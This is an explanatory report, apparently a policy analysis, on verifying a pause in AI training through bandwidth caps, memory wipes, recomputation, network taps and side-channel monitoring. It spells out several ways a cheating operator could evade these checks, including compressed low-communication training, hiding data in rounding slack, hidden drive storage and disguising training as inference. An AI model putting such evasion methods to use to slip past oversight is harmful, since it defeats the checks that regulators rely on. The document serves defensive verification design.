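In pretraining, a developer usually runs many copies of the model at once, each on its own group of chips and with its own share of the text. At each step, every copy calculates slightly different changes to the weights, and the chips average these changes before the next step so that the copies stay identical. Each copy's changes include a number for every weight, so they take up about as much data as the model itself.

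Copies of a model that serve customers don't need to exchange data, because they work on separate tasks. One can translate a letter while another fixes a program.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the data rates needed to train and to run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a training update is 1.3 terabytes. If each group of chips sends and receives one update every ten seconds, the group needs about 270 gigabytes per second. A rack of 72 chips running the same model for customers might handle 10,000 tokens per second per chip. At two bytes per token, that is only 1.4 megabytes per second, less than a hundred-thousandth of the rate for training.

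Inference needs fast links between the chips inside a rack, but interconnect limits don't restrict those links. A few racks are enough to serve even a very large model. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that "a handful of racks" could run eight copies of a model with a trillion weights, and it assumes 8,000 racks for training a model of that size.

### Removing the fast network

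An AI data centre typically has two networks. One connects the racks to each other for training, and the other carries customers' requests and loads models. The AI Futures Project would physically remove the training network. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, Clymer estimates that this network runs at about 400 GB/s between racks and suggests replacing it with connections of about 100 MB/s. Restricting the training network is probably the easiest of the measures to check, since an inspector can see whether a cable is there.

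Capping the speed of only one network would not be enough, because the ordinary data-centre network is fast too. Its links run at 50 GB/s, according to *Memory Wipes*, a post by Amodo Design, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment. One such link could carry a 1 TB update in 20 seconds, so governments would have to cap that network's speed as well.

### How low could the cap be?

Clymer suggests limiting each rack to 100 kilobytes per second (KB/s), based on Google's traffic. In late 2025, Google had roughly 3 million H100 equivalents and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. With 100 H100 equivalents to a rack, that comes to about 6,000 tokens per second per rack, or around 20 KB/s.

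But this is an average over all of Google's chips, including any that were idle or training models. A rack working as fast as the one in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate would need 1.4 MB/s, so a cap of 100 KB/s would limit it to about 7% of its normal output.

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the verification startup Lucid Computing, leaves much more room. It allows up to 6 MB/s for incoming text, including encryption and formatting, and 30 to 60 MB/s for a rack whose customers send many images. Lucid would set the cap at 125 MB/s.

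A cap of 10 MB/s on data links would suit a service that handles mostly text. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB, so sending one full update would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Standard training needs an update about every ten seconds, so it would run about 10,000 times slower under the cap.

However, a cheat would replace standard training with low-communication training, which could also connect many small hidden sites. Covenant-72B's developers trained 20 copies of the 72-billion-weight model this way. The copies exchanged their weight changes every 30 steps, compressed to 1/146 of their size at four bytes per weight.

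For a trillion weights, the same compression reduces 4 TB to about 27 GB. If each step takes ten seconds, a rack computes for five minutes and then spends about 46 minutes sending the result. Each five minutes of training therefore takes about 51 minutes, a tenfold slowdown. In general,

slowdown = 1 + *D* / (*B* × *T*),

where *D* is the amount of data per exchange, *B* the cap and *T* the computing time between exchanges. The result depends heavily on the cap:

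| Cap per rack | Time to send a full 1 TB update | Time to send a compressed update | Slowdown with compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 MB/s | 2.2 hours | 3.7 minutes | 1.7 times |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 46 minutes | 10 times |
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 7.6 hours | 92 times |
| 100 KB/s | 116 days | 3.2 days | 910 times |

The last column assumes that a rack stops computing while it sends data. If a rack could do both at once, a cap of 125 MB/s would not slow it, but the lower caps would have nearly the same effect.

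### Would the tenfold figure hold at the frontier?

Nobody knows whether a frontier model would train well with so little communication. Covenant-72B is far smaller than the leading models, and its developers combined 20 copies, whereas a frontier data centre might need thousands. They also did not train the same model in the standard way for comparison, so it is unclear whether the reduced communication lowered its quality. In a controlled comparison using a model with 2 billion weights, 16 copies that exchanged changes every 50 steps did as well as standard training. This suggests that someone could covertly train a small model this way, but it is weak evidence about a model with a trillion weights.

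The calculation also counts only the data a rack sends. The rack has to receive the other racks' changes too, which takes longer if they affect different weights and so don't combine into one small update. For both reasons, a real attempt today would probably be slowed more than tenfold.

Better methods could reduce the slowdown, and a cheat would have years to look for them during a long pause. Clymer thinks developers can already exchange updates about 2,000 times less often than in standard training without losing much, and compress them at least a hundredfold. Training data is much smaller than the updates calculated from it, so far more compression may be possible in principle.

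Even if it holds, a tenfold slowdown is not enough between rival states. At a tenth of their normal efficiency, China's roughly 2.8 million H100 equivalents would still do the work of 280,000, but a year's warning of another Astra-sized run requires keeping that figure to between 42,000 and 95,000. The limits would have to slow China's chips by a factor of 30 to 70, even if China had no hidden ones. In the table, only caps of 1 MB/s or less do that.

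### Testing the limits on real chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested interconnect limits on a small cluster of two servers, each with two A100 chips, connected by an ordinary network link. They measured the traffic while the servers did various permitted and forbidden work.

Training two language models, with about 8 billion and 4 billion weights, produced an average of 1 to 3 GB/s of traffic between the servers. A chatbot answering questions produced about 10 KB/s. Generating images produced bursts of up to 700 KB/s, and generating short videos produced less because each video took so long to compute. All inference traffic stayed below 1 MB/s once the model was loaded.

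They then tried to evade their own monitor with a basic form of low-communication training, in which the servers exchanged updates only every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. But the exchanges still caused spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s, and the monitor raised an alarm.

With a hard cap of 1 MB/s instead of an alarm, sending that 100 GB would have taken 28 hours. At the measured speeds, the original run would have lasted about an hour and a half, so the cap would have slowed this attempt roughly twentyfold.

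The test shows a real difference in traffic, but the attack was easy to catch. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it naive, and they don't report compressing the changes. Compression like Covenant-72B's would have reduced the total to around 1 GB, below the 2 GB per hour that their second alarm allows. A more convincing test would compress the changes and use many more chips.

The monitor was also software running on the prover's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as trivial to fool. It took a reading only every 15 seconds and did not watch every possible connection. It might be good enough for a company that wants to demonstrate good faith. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think the company's engineers could install it in a couple of weeks. Rival states would need a separate device that physically limits the traffic.

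Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design has built a traffic limiter, and they describe it as a success. It uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors, to limit the traffic of each server in a rack. The same kind of card can also fingerprint traffic, and Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* measures how fast it can do so. Clymer thinks governments could install secure limiters within about a year. Lucid suggests connecting two limiters in a row, one made by each side, so that neither country has to trust the other's equipment.

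Confidential information is easier to protect with these limits than with most other checks. The device only needs to measure how much data passes, so the operator can encrypt all of it, and inspectors never see the model's weights or what customers write.

### Making large models impossible to fit

Lucid's traffic-shaping design relies on memory as well as speed. It divides a data centre into pods, each just large enough to serve an approved model. A pod might be one rack of 72 GB200 chips, with 13.5 TB of fast memory and 17 TB of slower memory. Lucid estimates that today's largest models have about 6 trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights take up 6 TB, which leaves room for customers' conversations.

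A cheat who wanted to train a model ten times larger would need about 480 TB of memory, because training stores several numbers for each weight. The model would need at least 16 pods. Each pod would hold one section of the model and pass its intermediate results to the next, for every token. To make this harder, a router would send all incoming data to a randomly chosen pod.

Lucid estimates that training would need at least 350 times as many chips as usual. The calculation goes roughly like this:

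1. Without limits, each pod could train on 12,000 tokens per second.
2. With 16 sections, each token crosses 15 boundaries on the way forward and 15 on the way back. At about 8 KB per crossing after compression, that is 246 KB per token.
3. Only one pod in 16 holds the right section, so random routing multiplies the traffic by 16, to 3.9 MB per token.
4. At 125 MB/s, a pod can therefore train on only about 32 tokens per second, roughly 370 times fewer than without limits.

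These are a vendor's estimates from an AI-generated appendix, and the vendor had not built the design or let anyone attack it. The appendix also identifies a serious weakness. If the operator could choose which pods share a router, it could group all the pods with the same section, and the penalty might fall to about 25 times. To prevent this, Lucid would have auditors assign the pods at random and reshuffle them regularly.

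The design is much weaker at blocking the training of smaller models. Training a model with a trillion weights takes 8 to 16 TB of memory, so each pod could hold a complete copy. The pods could then use low-communication training, which the 125 MB/s cap would slow by less than a factor of two. Random routing would not add much protection, because every pod needs the same combined update.

Lucid acknowledges that it aims only to stop models larger than today's. But a pause is meant to stop more capable models, and better training methods can make a model more capable without making it larger. A lower cap would help, since halving it doubles the penalty. At 10 MB/s, Lucid's formula gives a penalty of over 4,500 times for the very large model, though racks that handle many images would need an exception to that cap.

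Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a testbed that Lucid runs on racks of H100s. A government-funded red team, tasked with defeating the equipment, chooses the tests and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid planned to test traffic shaping in a similar setting. Such independent results would be much better evidence than the present estimates.

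### Wiping the memory

A cap on data links limits how fast a forbidden model can enter a rack, but a cheater could still transfer one over days or weeks. Regular memory wipes would erase the partial copy before the transfer finished. After each wipe, the operator would reload an approved model from a server that inspectors had checked.

It is difficult to prove that the operator has erased everything. Amodo Design uses a method called proof of secure erasure, in which the operator must fill the memory with numbers that leave no room for anything else. The verifier sends a starting value, and the rack calculates a long series of numbers from it, each depending on earlier ones. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows very little time for an answer. If the operator had kept a secret model in some of that memory, the rack would be missing the numbers that belong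 there and would have to calculate them again.

The method works only if recalculating a missing number takes longer than the time allowed. Amodo assumed a limit of one millisecond, in which the processor it tested could do about 41,000 calculations, and arranged the numbers so that recalculating a missing one takes at least 65,536. Filling 130 GB of memory this way would at first have taken about 61 hours, but dividing the memory into smaller pieces and filling them in parallel made it much faster.

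Amodo tested the method on a Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer, and on a server with H200 chips. It estimates from the server test that wiping the working memory of a GB200 server would take 43 minutes. A whole rack should take about as long if all its servers start together. They would have to do so anyway, to stop the operator from moving data between them.

Disks are much slower. When Amodo filled an ordinary 1 TB drive, the write speed fell from an advertised 4,000 MB/s to an average of about 160 MB/s once the drive's fast cache was full. Filling the drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage would take about 24 hours to fill. This widely repeated figure is extrapolated from one slow drive, and Amodo has not measured it on a GB200. Better drives, or several written at once, could be much faster.

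Some memory cannot be wiped, because the computer needs a basic operating system to carry out the wipe. Amodo hopes to keep this memory below about 1 GB. But drives also contain spare storage that the computer cannot normally reach. An operator who can rewrite a drive's internal software might hide data there, possibly more than 100 TB across a rack, which is enough for a hundred copies of a 1 TB model.

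The best solution is probably to remove the disks from the racks and keep stored models on separate, monitored servers. That would avoid the 24-hour wipe and most of the hidden storage. Amodo lists this as a question for future work, along with how to wipe network switches, which also have memory.

### How often would inspectors have to wipe?

Low-communication training keeps each data exchange small, but the changes to the model accumulate. After a few weeks, a covertly trained model would differ from the approved one in nearly every weight. A rack that had just been wiped would have to receive all of those changes before it could rejoin the training.

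With a 10 MB/s cap, a rack would take 28 hours to receive 1 TB, so a daily wipe would erase the data before the transfer finished. The wipe would take 3% of the day. But researchers have compressed models 16-fold with little loss of ability, and that much compression would cut the transfer to 1.7 hours, so the rack could spend most of each day training.

A cap of 1 MB/s would stretch the same transfer to 17 hours. Two wipes a day would then prevent it from finishing and take up 6% of the rack's time. The busiest text services would lose more from the lower cap, which would limit them to about 70% of their normal output. If inference is allowed for economic reasons, this loss may still be acceptable, and the operator could reduce it by compressing the text.

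Clymer would wipe memory far more often, every few minutes, because someone cheating might divide a model into many small, independent parts. Even at 100 KB/s, a 3 GB part could enter a rack in about eight hours. Nobody has shown that a frontier model still works well when divided into parts of a few megabytes, so wipes every few minutes would probably prevent this kind of cheating. But each wipe currently takes 43 minutes, so wiping that often isn't possible yet.

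### Training that stays inside a rack

Limits on the links between racks don't affect training within a single rack. Lucid assumes that a GB200 rack can do about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in training. At that speed, one rack could reach MIRI's limit for further training of an existing model (10²³ FLOP) in four days and its limit for new models (10²⁴ FLOP) in 40 days. A run the size of Astra's (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) would take about 55 years.

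Interconnect limits are therefore suited to stopping large pretraining runs, but enforcing a strict rule on fine-tuning would require other measures too. A data centre could also run thousands of small training experiments in separate racks and send out only the results. Memory wipes would interrupt these experiments if inspectors let only approved models back in. With two wipes a day, one GB200 rack could do at most about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP of training before losing its progress, unless it could save that progress elsewhere.

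Saving a trained model means sending its changed weights out through the capped data link. Methods that adjust only a small fraction of the weights produce much smaller files, which would be easier to send out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list these methods among the cases they have not tested.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to stop because declared racks could generate rollouts for a hidden site, and the text they sent back could easily fit under a data-link cap designed for chatbots.

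The bottleneck is getting new versions of the model into the racks. A full 1 TB model would take 28 hours to enter each rack at 10 MB/s, whereas developers normally refresh the model every few minutes. But rollouts from a somewhat outdated version can still be useful, and the hidden site could send small changes instead of the whole model. Clymer thinks a delay of a few hours between versions would probably not matter much, and concludes that existing forms of verification would hardly slow this kind of training.

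Frequent wipes would help by forcing every rack to receive all the changes again. The most direct solution, though, is to check that the text leaving the rack came from an approved model. Clymer thinks that either very frequent wipes or checks that are accurate enough would make covert reinforcement learning impractical with current methods. Getting around them would probably take at least a year, unless AI systems were already doing much of the research. In a later note, Clymer was more optimistic about developing the checks at short notice than about the wipes.

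MIRI's *Summary* of its 2024 report on verification similarly warns that indirect measures in general are hard to make reliable against a determined opponent, especially as training methods improve.

### Images and video

Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that generating video is less of a problem than expected for a data cap designed for text, because the chips spend a long time computing each clip. However, their servers were small and handled only one request every two seconds. A full rack generating images could easily need more than 1 MB/s.

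Incoming video is a bigger problem. An AI agent that watches a computer screen, or a robot that sends video from its cameras, may need a fast connection into the rack all day. At the 60 MB/s that Lucid allows for services with many images, a 1 TB model could enter the rack in less than five hours.

Operators could put these services on separate racks with a higher cap and more frequent wipes. Wiping every four hours would prevent that full transfer, but it would take up 18% of the racks' time and would not stop smaller updates, so it would make sense to have few of these racks or to check their output more thoroughly. Alternatively, a pause could restrict video services at first and allow more of them as the checks improved.

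### The cost to ordinary services

Removing the fast network would have little effect on a company that serves text from single racks, but others would have to rebuild their systems. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that inference services often spread a model over dozens of chips in many servers. Older servers with eight chips each would have to stay connected in small groups. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart suggested groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only enough bandwidth for text outside it.

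Some services also use one group of chips to read a customer's prompt and another to write the answer. The first group sends the second its saved calculations, which are far larger than the text. Operators could probably keep both jobs inside one rack, though they would lose some flexibility in assigning work.

Lucid's random routing would be more expensive. A chatbot normally keeps its calculations from earlier in a conversation, so it only has to process what is new. If each message goes to a different pod, the new pod has to process the entire conversation again. For an agent that works through 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each, the number of tokens processed rises from 100,000 to 2.55 million. Reading tokens takes less computation than writing them, but 25 times as much reading would still be a heavy burden on the long tasks for which companies increasingly use AI. Lucid would also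 move web searches and program execution outside the pods, and calls this the most burdensome part of the design for developers.

Any cap needs an exception for loading models, since loading 1 TB at 10 MB/s would take 28 hours. The inspectors' server could check the weights and then send them over a fast link that is open only for loading. Sending 1 TB at 50 GB/s would take about 20 seconds per link. The exception has to be secure, because anyone who could load an unapproved model through it would bypass the cap.

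Limits on data links may do more harm to inference customers as inference changes. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) studies optical links that could let chips in several racks work together on long prompts and start answering sooner. Its results come from a mathematical model, not working equipment. But if such links become common, companies will design services around them, and removing them will hurt customers much more than it would today. Governments could avoid some of this harm by agreeing on the limits early, while most models still fit in one rack.

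## Can an inspector confirm that only the approved model ran?

Bandwidth caps and memory wipes limit how much data enters and leaves a rack, but an answer from a forbidden model is no larger than one from an approved model. To tell them apart, an inspector can run the approved model again on the same prompt and compare the results. This check, known as recomputation or replay, takes too much compute to apply to every answer, but checking a small random sample makes large-scale cheating very risky.

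### From the network cable to the verdict

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes a system that governments could add to existing data centres. The paper assumes two rival states, each working with all its own companies. It also assumes that the operator's side wants to cheat undetected and that the inspecting side wants to steal secrets.

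The system relies on hashes, the same kind of digital fingerprint that could identify an approved model. Anyone who has a file can calculate its hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file. An operator can therefore hand over the hash of a secret record today and prove later that it has not altered the record. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The developer gives the verifier the hashes of its approved models and of the software that runs them.
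2. Engineers divide the chips into units of perhaps a few hundred and put a network tap on every cable that connects a unit to the outside.
3. The tap hashes all the traffic, a few packets at a time, and sends only the hashes to both sides. The operator keeps the traffic itself, with a list of which hashes belong to which request.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to put the matching prompts and answers into a sealed machine inside the data centre, along with details of how the chips did the calculation.
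5. The sealed machine checks this material against the hashes, runs the approved model on each prompt and compares the result with the recorded answer.
6. If everything matches, the machine reports only that the sample passed. If something doesn't, it reports the hashes of the suspicious records.

The operator has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick, so it cannot prepare honest records just for the inspection. It fails the test if it does not produce a requested record or produces one that does not match its hash. If the recomputed answer differs from the recorded one, the cause could be cheating or a technical fault, and the two sides have to investigate.

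Network taps already exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices to record and timestamp trading traffic in Frankfurt. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's external links would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre itself, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Taps on the links inside a data centre would be much harder to build, because those links carry far more data.

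Storage should be affordable too. At two bytes per token, Google's 480 trillion tokens a month would take up about 1 petabyte. The tap estimate allows for total traffic up to 100 times the expected text, or 96 petabytes a month. Storing that would take about $2 million of hard drives at an assumed $20 per terabyte.

Traffic that doesn't come from a model is a bigger problem for verification than for storage. Engineers log in, servers load files, and monitoring software sends out reports, and an inspector can't check any of this by rerunning the model. Cankaya wants operators to make all or nearly all outgoing traffic reproducible, but asks other engineers how feasible that is.

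Taps also give an inspector no information about untapped chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which sets out a detailed tap design, does not cover undeclared data centres.

### How many answers does the verifier have to check?

If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

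*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Cankaya's working paper uses the example of 200,000 GPUs that answer about 17 billion requests a day. Suppose 0.1% of those answers, or 17 million, come from a forbidden model. If the verifier checks 3,000 answers, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them:

| Answers checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false | If 0.01% are false |
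|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 30,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

The number of checks does not depend on the size of the data centre. Checking 3,000 answers out of 17 billion means recomputing about one in 5.7 million, so the sealed machine can be small.

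Cheating also becomes easier to detect over time. A cheat who falsifies 0.01% of answers has a 74% chance of going undetected through one day of 3,000 checks, but only a 5% chance over ten days. A covert training run that depended on those answers for months would almost certainly be caught. This is a strong deterrent if the cheat wants to stay in the agreement, because one failed check is enough to expose it.

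Sampling is much worse at catching rare violations. If 100 of the 17 billion daily answers were false, 3,000 checks a day would have about a 0.6% chance of finding one in a year. Missing a few short false messages may be tolerable, but a single false record could be very large. The verifier should therefore limit the size of each record and choose samples by the amount of data or chip time they represent, so that large records are more likely to be checked.

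The formula also assumes that a check always catches a false record and never fails an honest one. If a hardware fault spoiled one honest record in a million, 3,000 checks a day would produce about one false alarm a year at each data centre, or about two a week across 100 data centres. Cankaya recommends that both sides study typical faults in advance and agree on how to investigate a mismatch, and cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

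### Why an honest calculation may not match

Even when nobody cheats, two runs of the same model on the same prompt can give different answers, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the second 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

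An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel. The order in which it adds them depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip handles at once). A different order can change the total slightly because of rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small change can affect which one the software picks, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ too.

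A verifier could allow for this by accepting answers that are close enough, but the operator could then hide information in its choice among the answers that would pass. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, Clymer puts the unexplained error in current prototypes at about 1%. If each rack's output were capped at 100 KB/s, up to 1 KB/s of it could be hidden data, or about 86 MB a day. Checking more samples would not reveal the hidden data, because every record would pass.

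The better solution is to make the recomputation exact, which seems more achievable than people had thought. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran models from several developers, including Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, on standard inference software. Repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different chips, if the chip type, software, number format, division of the model among chips, and batch size were the same.

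The only truly random results came from certain routines for models with compressed weights, which let the chip add partial results in whatever order they finished. When Cankaya switched the same Qwen model to a different routine, its results became repeatable. An operator would therefore have to avoid a few routines and record one number, the batch size, at each step. The software that picks tokens would also have to use random numbers that the verifier could reproduce. Otherwise, the operator could hide information in its choice of those numbers.

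The verifier may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip, and it correctly predicted every bit of a calculation by Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights. However, the program is a proof of concept that nobody has optimised for speed. Someone would have to write similar programs for Google's TPUs and other chips, and keep them up to date as inference software changed.

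Developers can also rewrite their software so that the batch size doesn't affect the results. Cankaya reports that a version published by Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 reduced throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek claims minimal loss for the version in its V4 models. A 20% loss would be a serious problem for a company short of chips, whereas recording the batch size adds almost no overhead.

Some companies already sell a version of exact recomputation. *EigenAI* (2026) describes one such service, whose operators put up a financial stake, sign the hashes of their inputs and outputs, and have to run everything on one type of chip. When someone challenges an answer, other machines repeat the calculation. Requiring a single type of chip is easy for a new service but harder for a country's existing data centres, which contain many types.

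### What else was the machine doing?

Even perfect recomputation shows only that the recorded answers came from the approved model. The rack could have had capacity left to run something else. To rule this out, the verifier has to compare the recorded work with the total amount of work the rack could have done in the same period.

The verifier recomputes a sample of the recorded requests and measures how much chip time or memory they need. It then estimates the total for all of the recorded requests and compares that with the rack's capacity. Clymer calls this proof of work when the verifier measures chip time and proof of memory when it measures memory.

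For example, a rack of 72 chips that generates 10,000 tokens per second per chip can produce about 62 billion tokens a day. If its records show 50 billion, they account for 80% of its capacity. The other 20% may be idle time overnight, but the verifier can't confirm that. The operator could fill those hours with overnight jobs for customers or with a pointless calculation set by the verifier. It could also switch some chips off in a way that the verifier can confirm.

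A rack's true capacity is also hard to know. If the operator secretly made its inference software 10% faster, the rack could do all its declared work with about 9% of its time left over. The verifier would have to measure the rack using the best software available and repeat the test as software improved.

Rounding errors could help an inspector detect hidden requests. The errors depend on batch size, so processing hidden requests alongside the declared ones can change the last digits of the declared results. But Cankaya found that batches of four and five sometimes gave identical results, and that batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. The method would probably catch some hidden requests but miss many that involved long prompts.

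Proof of memory aims to leave no room for a second model. The approved model stays in memory, and the verifier fills the remaining space with random data. The verifier then asks for pieces of the random data, as in a memory wipe, and also for pieces of the model. A rack that holds the data in its own memory can answer in about 0.1 microseconds. Fetching it from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds, and even a very fast solid-state drive needs about 3. The verifier could therefore detect data missing from the rack's memory by timing the answers.

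Memory use changes constantly on a working service, because the model stores calculations for each conversation and deletes them afterwards. The random data would have to expand and shrink to fill the free memory. The method would also require a device on the network to tell one server's memory from another's, unless inspectors put a probe in every server or disconnected the servers from each other during the test. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network device can make this distinction.

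An inspector could use a chip's electricity use to check what it is running, without relying on the operator's records. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second samples of electrical activity while chips ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. The moment when the chip updates the weights made training particularly easy to recognise.

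They then tried four ways of making training look like inference. An improved detector caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of them, even though it had not been trained on the method being used, but a developer trying to cheat would choose the fourth. With a 3% error rate, a meter that classified every five seconds of activity would also make about 500 mistakes a day for each chip, so inspectors would have to look for patterns over hours. The method can't distinguish an approved model from a forbidden one, because both are doing inference. It would be most useful for catching weight updates on chips that are supposed to be serving customers.

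### How accurate is accurate enough?

Clymer estimated how good these measures would have to be to slow training substantially with today's algorithms. Wiping memory every few minutes would be enough, as would proof of work or memory that accounted for more than 95% of computation, or recomputation that left less than 0.01% of the output available for hidden data. When writing the assessment, Clymer knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds.

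The 95% threshold assumes that a cheat may already have about 5% of its chips in hidden data centres, so another 5% would at most double its hidden computing power. If only 0.1% were hidden, the threshold would have to be much stricter.

The 0.01% threshold comes from research on how many rollouts a developer can discard. Clymer cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning began to work less well when the developers kept only one rollout in 16. A developer who cheated and could get only one rollout in 10,000 out of the data centre would have to discard a far larger share than in any published method.

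But at a very large scale, even a small percentage of the output can hide a lot of data. If 10,000 racks, holding about a million H100 equivalents in total, each send out 100 KB/s, then 0.01% of their output is 8.6 GB a day. That is about 4.3 billion tokens, or 860,000 rollouts of 5,000 tokens. In the main experiment by Sheng and colleagues, a small model learned from about 4 million rollouts, which this channel could carry in under five days. A frontier model would probably need many more, and the cheat would still have to get each new version of the model into the racks. Even so, it would be safer to limit the total amount of hidden data as well as its share of the output.

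In a later, more hopeful note, Clymer expected that engineers would probably have prototypes of some of these measures within a few months, and named recomputation and proof of memory as probably workable. The evidence for recomputation is now fairly good, since Cankaya's exact matches would remove most of the 1% error if they hold for frontier models on busy servers. Proof of memory has less evidence behind it because it depends heavily on timing measurements that nobody seems to have made.

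### Whose machine does the recomputing?

The recomputing machine needs the model's weights, the developer's software and the customers' conversations, which are the things the operator most wants to protect. A machine supplied by the verifier might secretly send them out, while one supplied by the operator might approve every sample.

For verification between rival states, Cankaya's working paper proposes at least three machines: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. They would use different hardware and software and sit in a sealed room inside the operator's data centre. Each would get the same data and repeat the same calculation. A verdict would leave the room only if all the machines agreed, and both sides would see everything that left.

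Each side would still need powerful AI chips to run a large model, and it might not trust those chips either. It could control them with a small, simple device. The device would give the chips the prompt but not the recorded answer, then compare their answer with the recorded one itself. A tampered chip could not fake a match without access to the recorded answer.

Nuclear inspectors have tried for decades to build shared electronics that both sides trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture in ways that are almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore relies on parts that inspectors can examine, such as fused glass fibres that split a light signal so that each side gets a copy.

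Two systems called CIVET and TRIS are a useful precedent. They analyse radiation from nuclear warheads and show inspectors only whether a warhead passed. But they do one fixed calculation on simple hardware, while an AI audit has to run very large models with software that changes often, so there are many more places to hide an attack.

The weights are the easiest secret to protect because they are so large. If the room leaked 1 kilobit per second, for example through radio signals or the power supply, a 1 TB model would take about 250 years to leak. But someone could describe a valuable training method in 5 KB, which would leak in 40 seconds, and a confidential government prompt might be even shorter.

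Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter, because the verifier could program its machine to search for something specific and report yes or no. The machine could leak one bit by failing on purpose, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. The room might need only three racks, which makes it much easier to guard than a whole data centre. But each monitored data centre would need its own room unless operators were willing to send their records elsewhere, and each extra room adds another place where information could leak.

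Customers would lose some privacy even if nothing leaked. A company that now deletes conversations after 30 days would have to keep them for as long as the verifier could ask for them, and stored records can be stolen. An agreement could set a short deadline for challenges, but the verifier would then be unable to re-examine old records with better software. If a sample failed, people might also have to read the conversation to find out why. Cankaya leaves the details of these investigations to the negotiators.

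For a pause within one country, a regulator could probably use a single machine controlled by an independent auditor, with legal penalties for disclosing secrets. Companies already give auditors access to confidential accounts. They would worry about leaks to competitors, but they would not need to defend the machine against a hostile government.

### Limiting the data behind each answer

Recomputation would leak much less if the verifier never had to see the model. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes to do this by checking the structure of the work instead of its content. A data centre's work is compartmentalized if it divides into small separate jobs. The operator has to be able to reproduce each output from a fixed copy of its weights and software, using only a small input and limited computation.

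Inference normally fits this description. A prompt of a million tokens takes up about 2 MB. The answer depends only on the prompt and the model, so the operator can rerun the job at any time, even after erasing everything else.

Training doesn't fit, because each step builds on all the earlier ones. The intermediate state of a training run for a model with a trillion weights takes up 8 to 16 TB, at least 4 million times as much as the prompt. A cheat would have three options, and each would break a rule:

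- If it supplied the training state as an input, the input would be far too large.
- If it left the state in the rack's memory, it could not reproduce the output from the fixed copy.
- If it repeated the whole training run within one job, it would need far too much computation. Training on a trillion tokens takes about 3 million times as many operations as reading a million-token prompt.

These margins are so wide that the limits do not have to be precise. An hour of compressed video might be 1 GB, and a limit that allowed this would still be thousands of times too low for the training state. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their checks while doing a frontier training run, even with a training method designed to evade those checks.

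The operator could do the recomputation on its own machine, because the verifier would need to control only how much data went in and out and how much computation the machine could do. This would protect secrets much better than using a machine the verifier had built. But the verifier would have no direct evidence of which model was running. The operator could choose an unapproved model as its fixed copy and generate rollouts for a hidden site, and each rollout would look like an ordinary small job.

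The proposal therefore seems much stronger against training inside a monitored data centre than against reinforcement learning split between declared and hidden chips. An agreement could partly address this weakness by controlling when operators replace the fixed copy. If they could replace it only once a month, a cheating operator would have to train on rollouts from models up to a month old. Inspectors could also load the approved weights themselves after a memory wipe, so that the fixed copy was one they had already checked.

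### Proofs that hide the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the underlying information. A developer could use one to prove that weights with a particular hash produced a particular answer to a particular prompt. The verifier would check the proof without seeing the weights, so the check would not require a sealed room or machines from both sides.

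Producing such a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. Cankaya's working paper cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a calculation on 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. At 40% of its maximum speed, the same chip could do the original calculation in about 0.4 seconds, so the proof took roughly 2,000 times as long.

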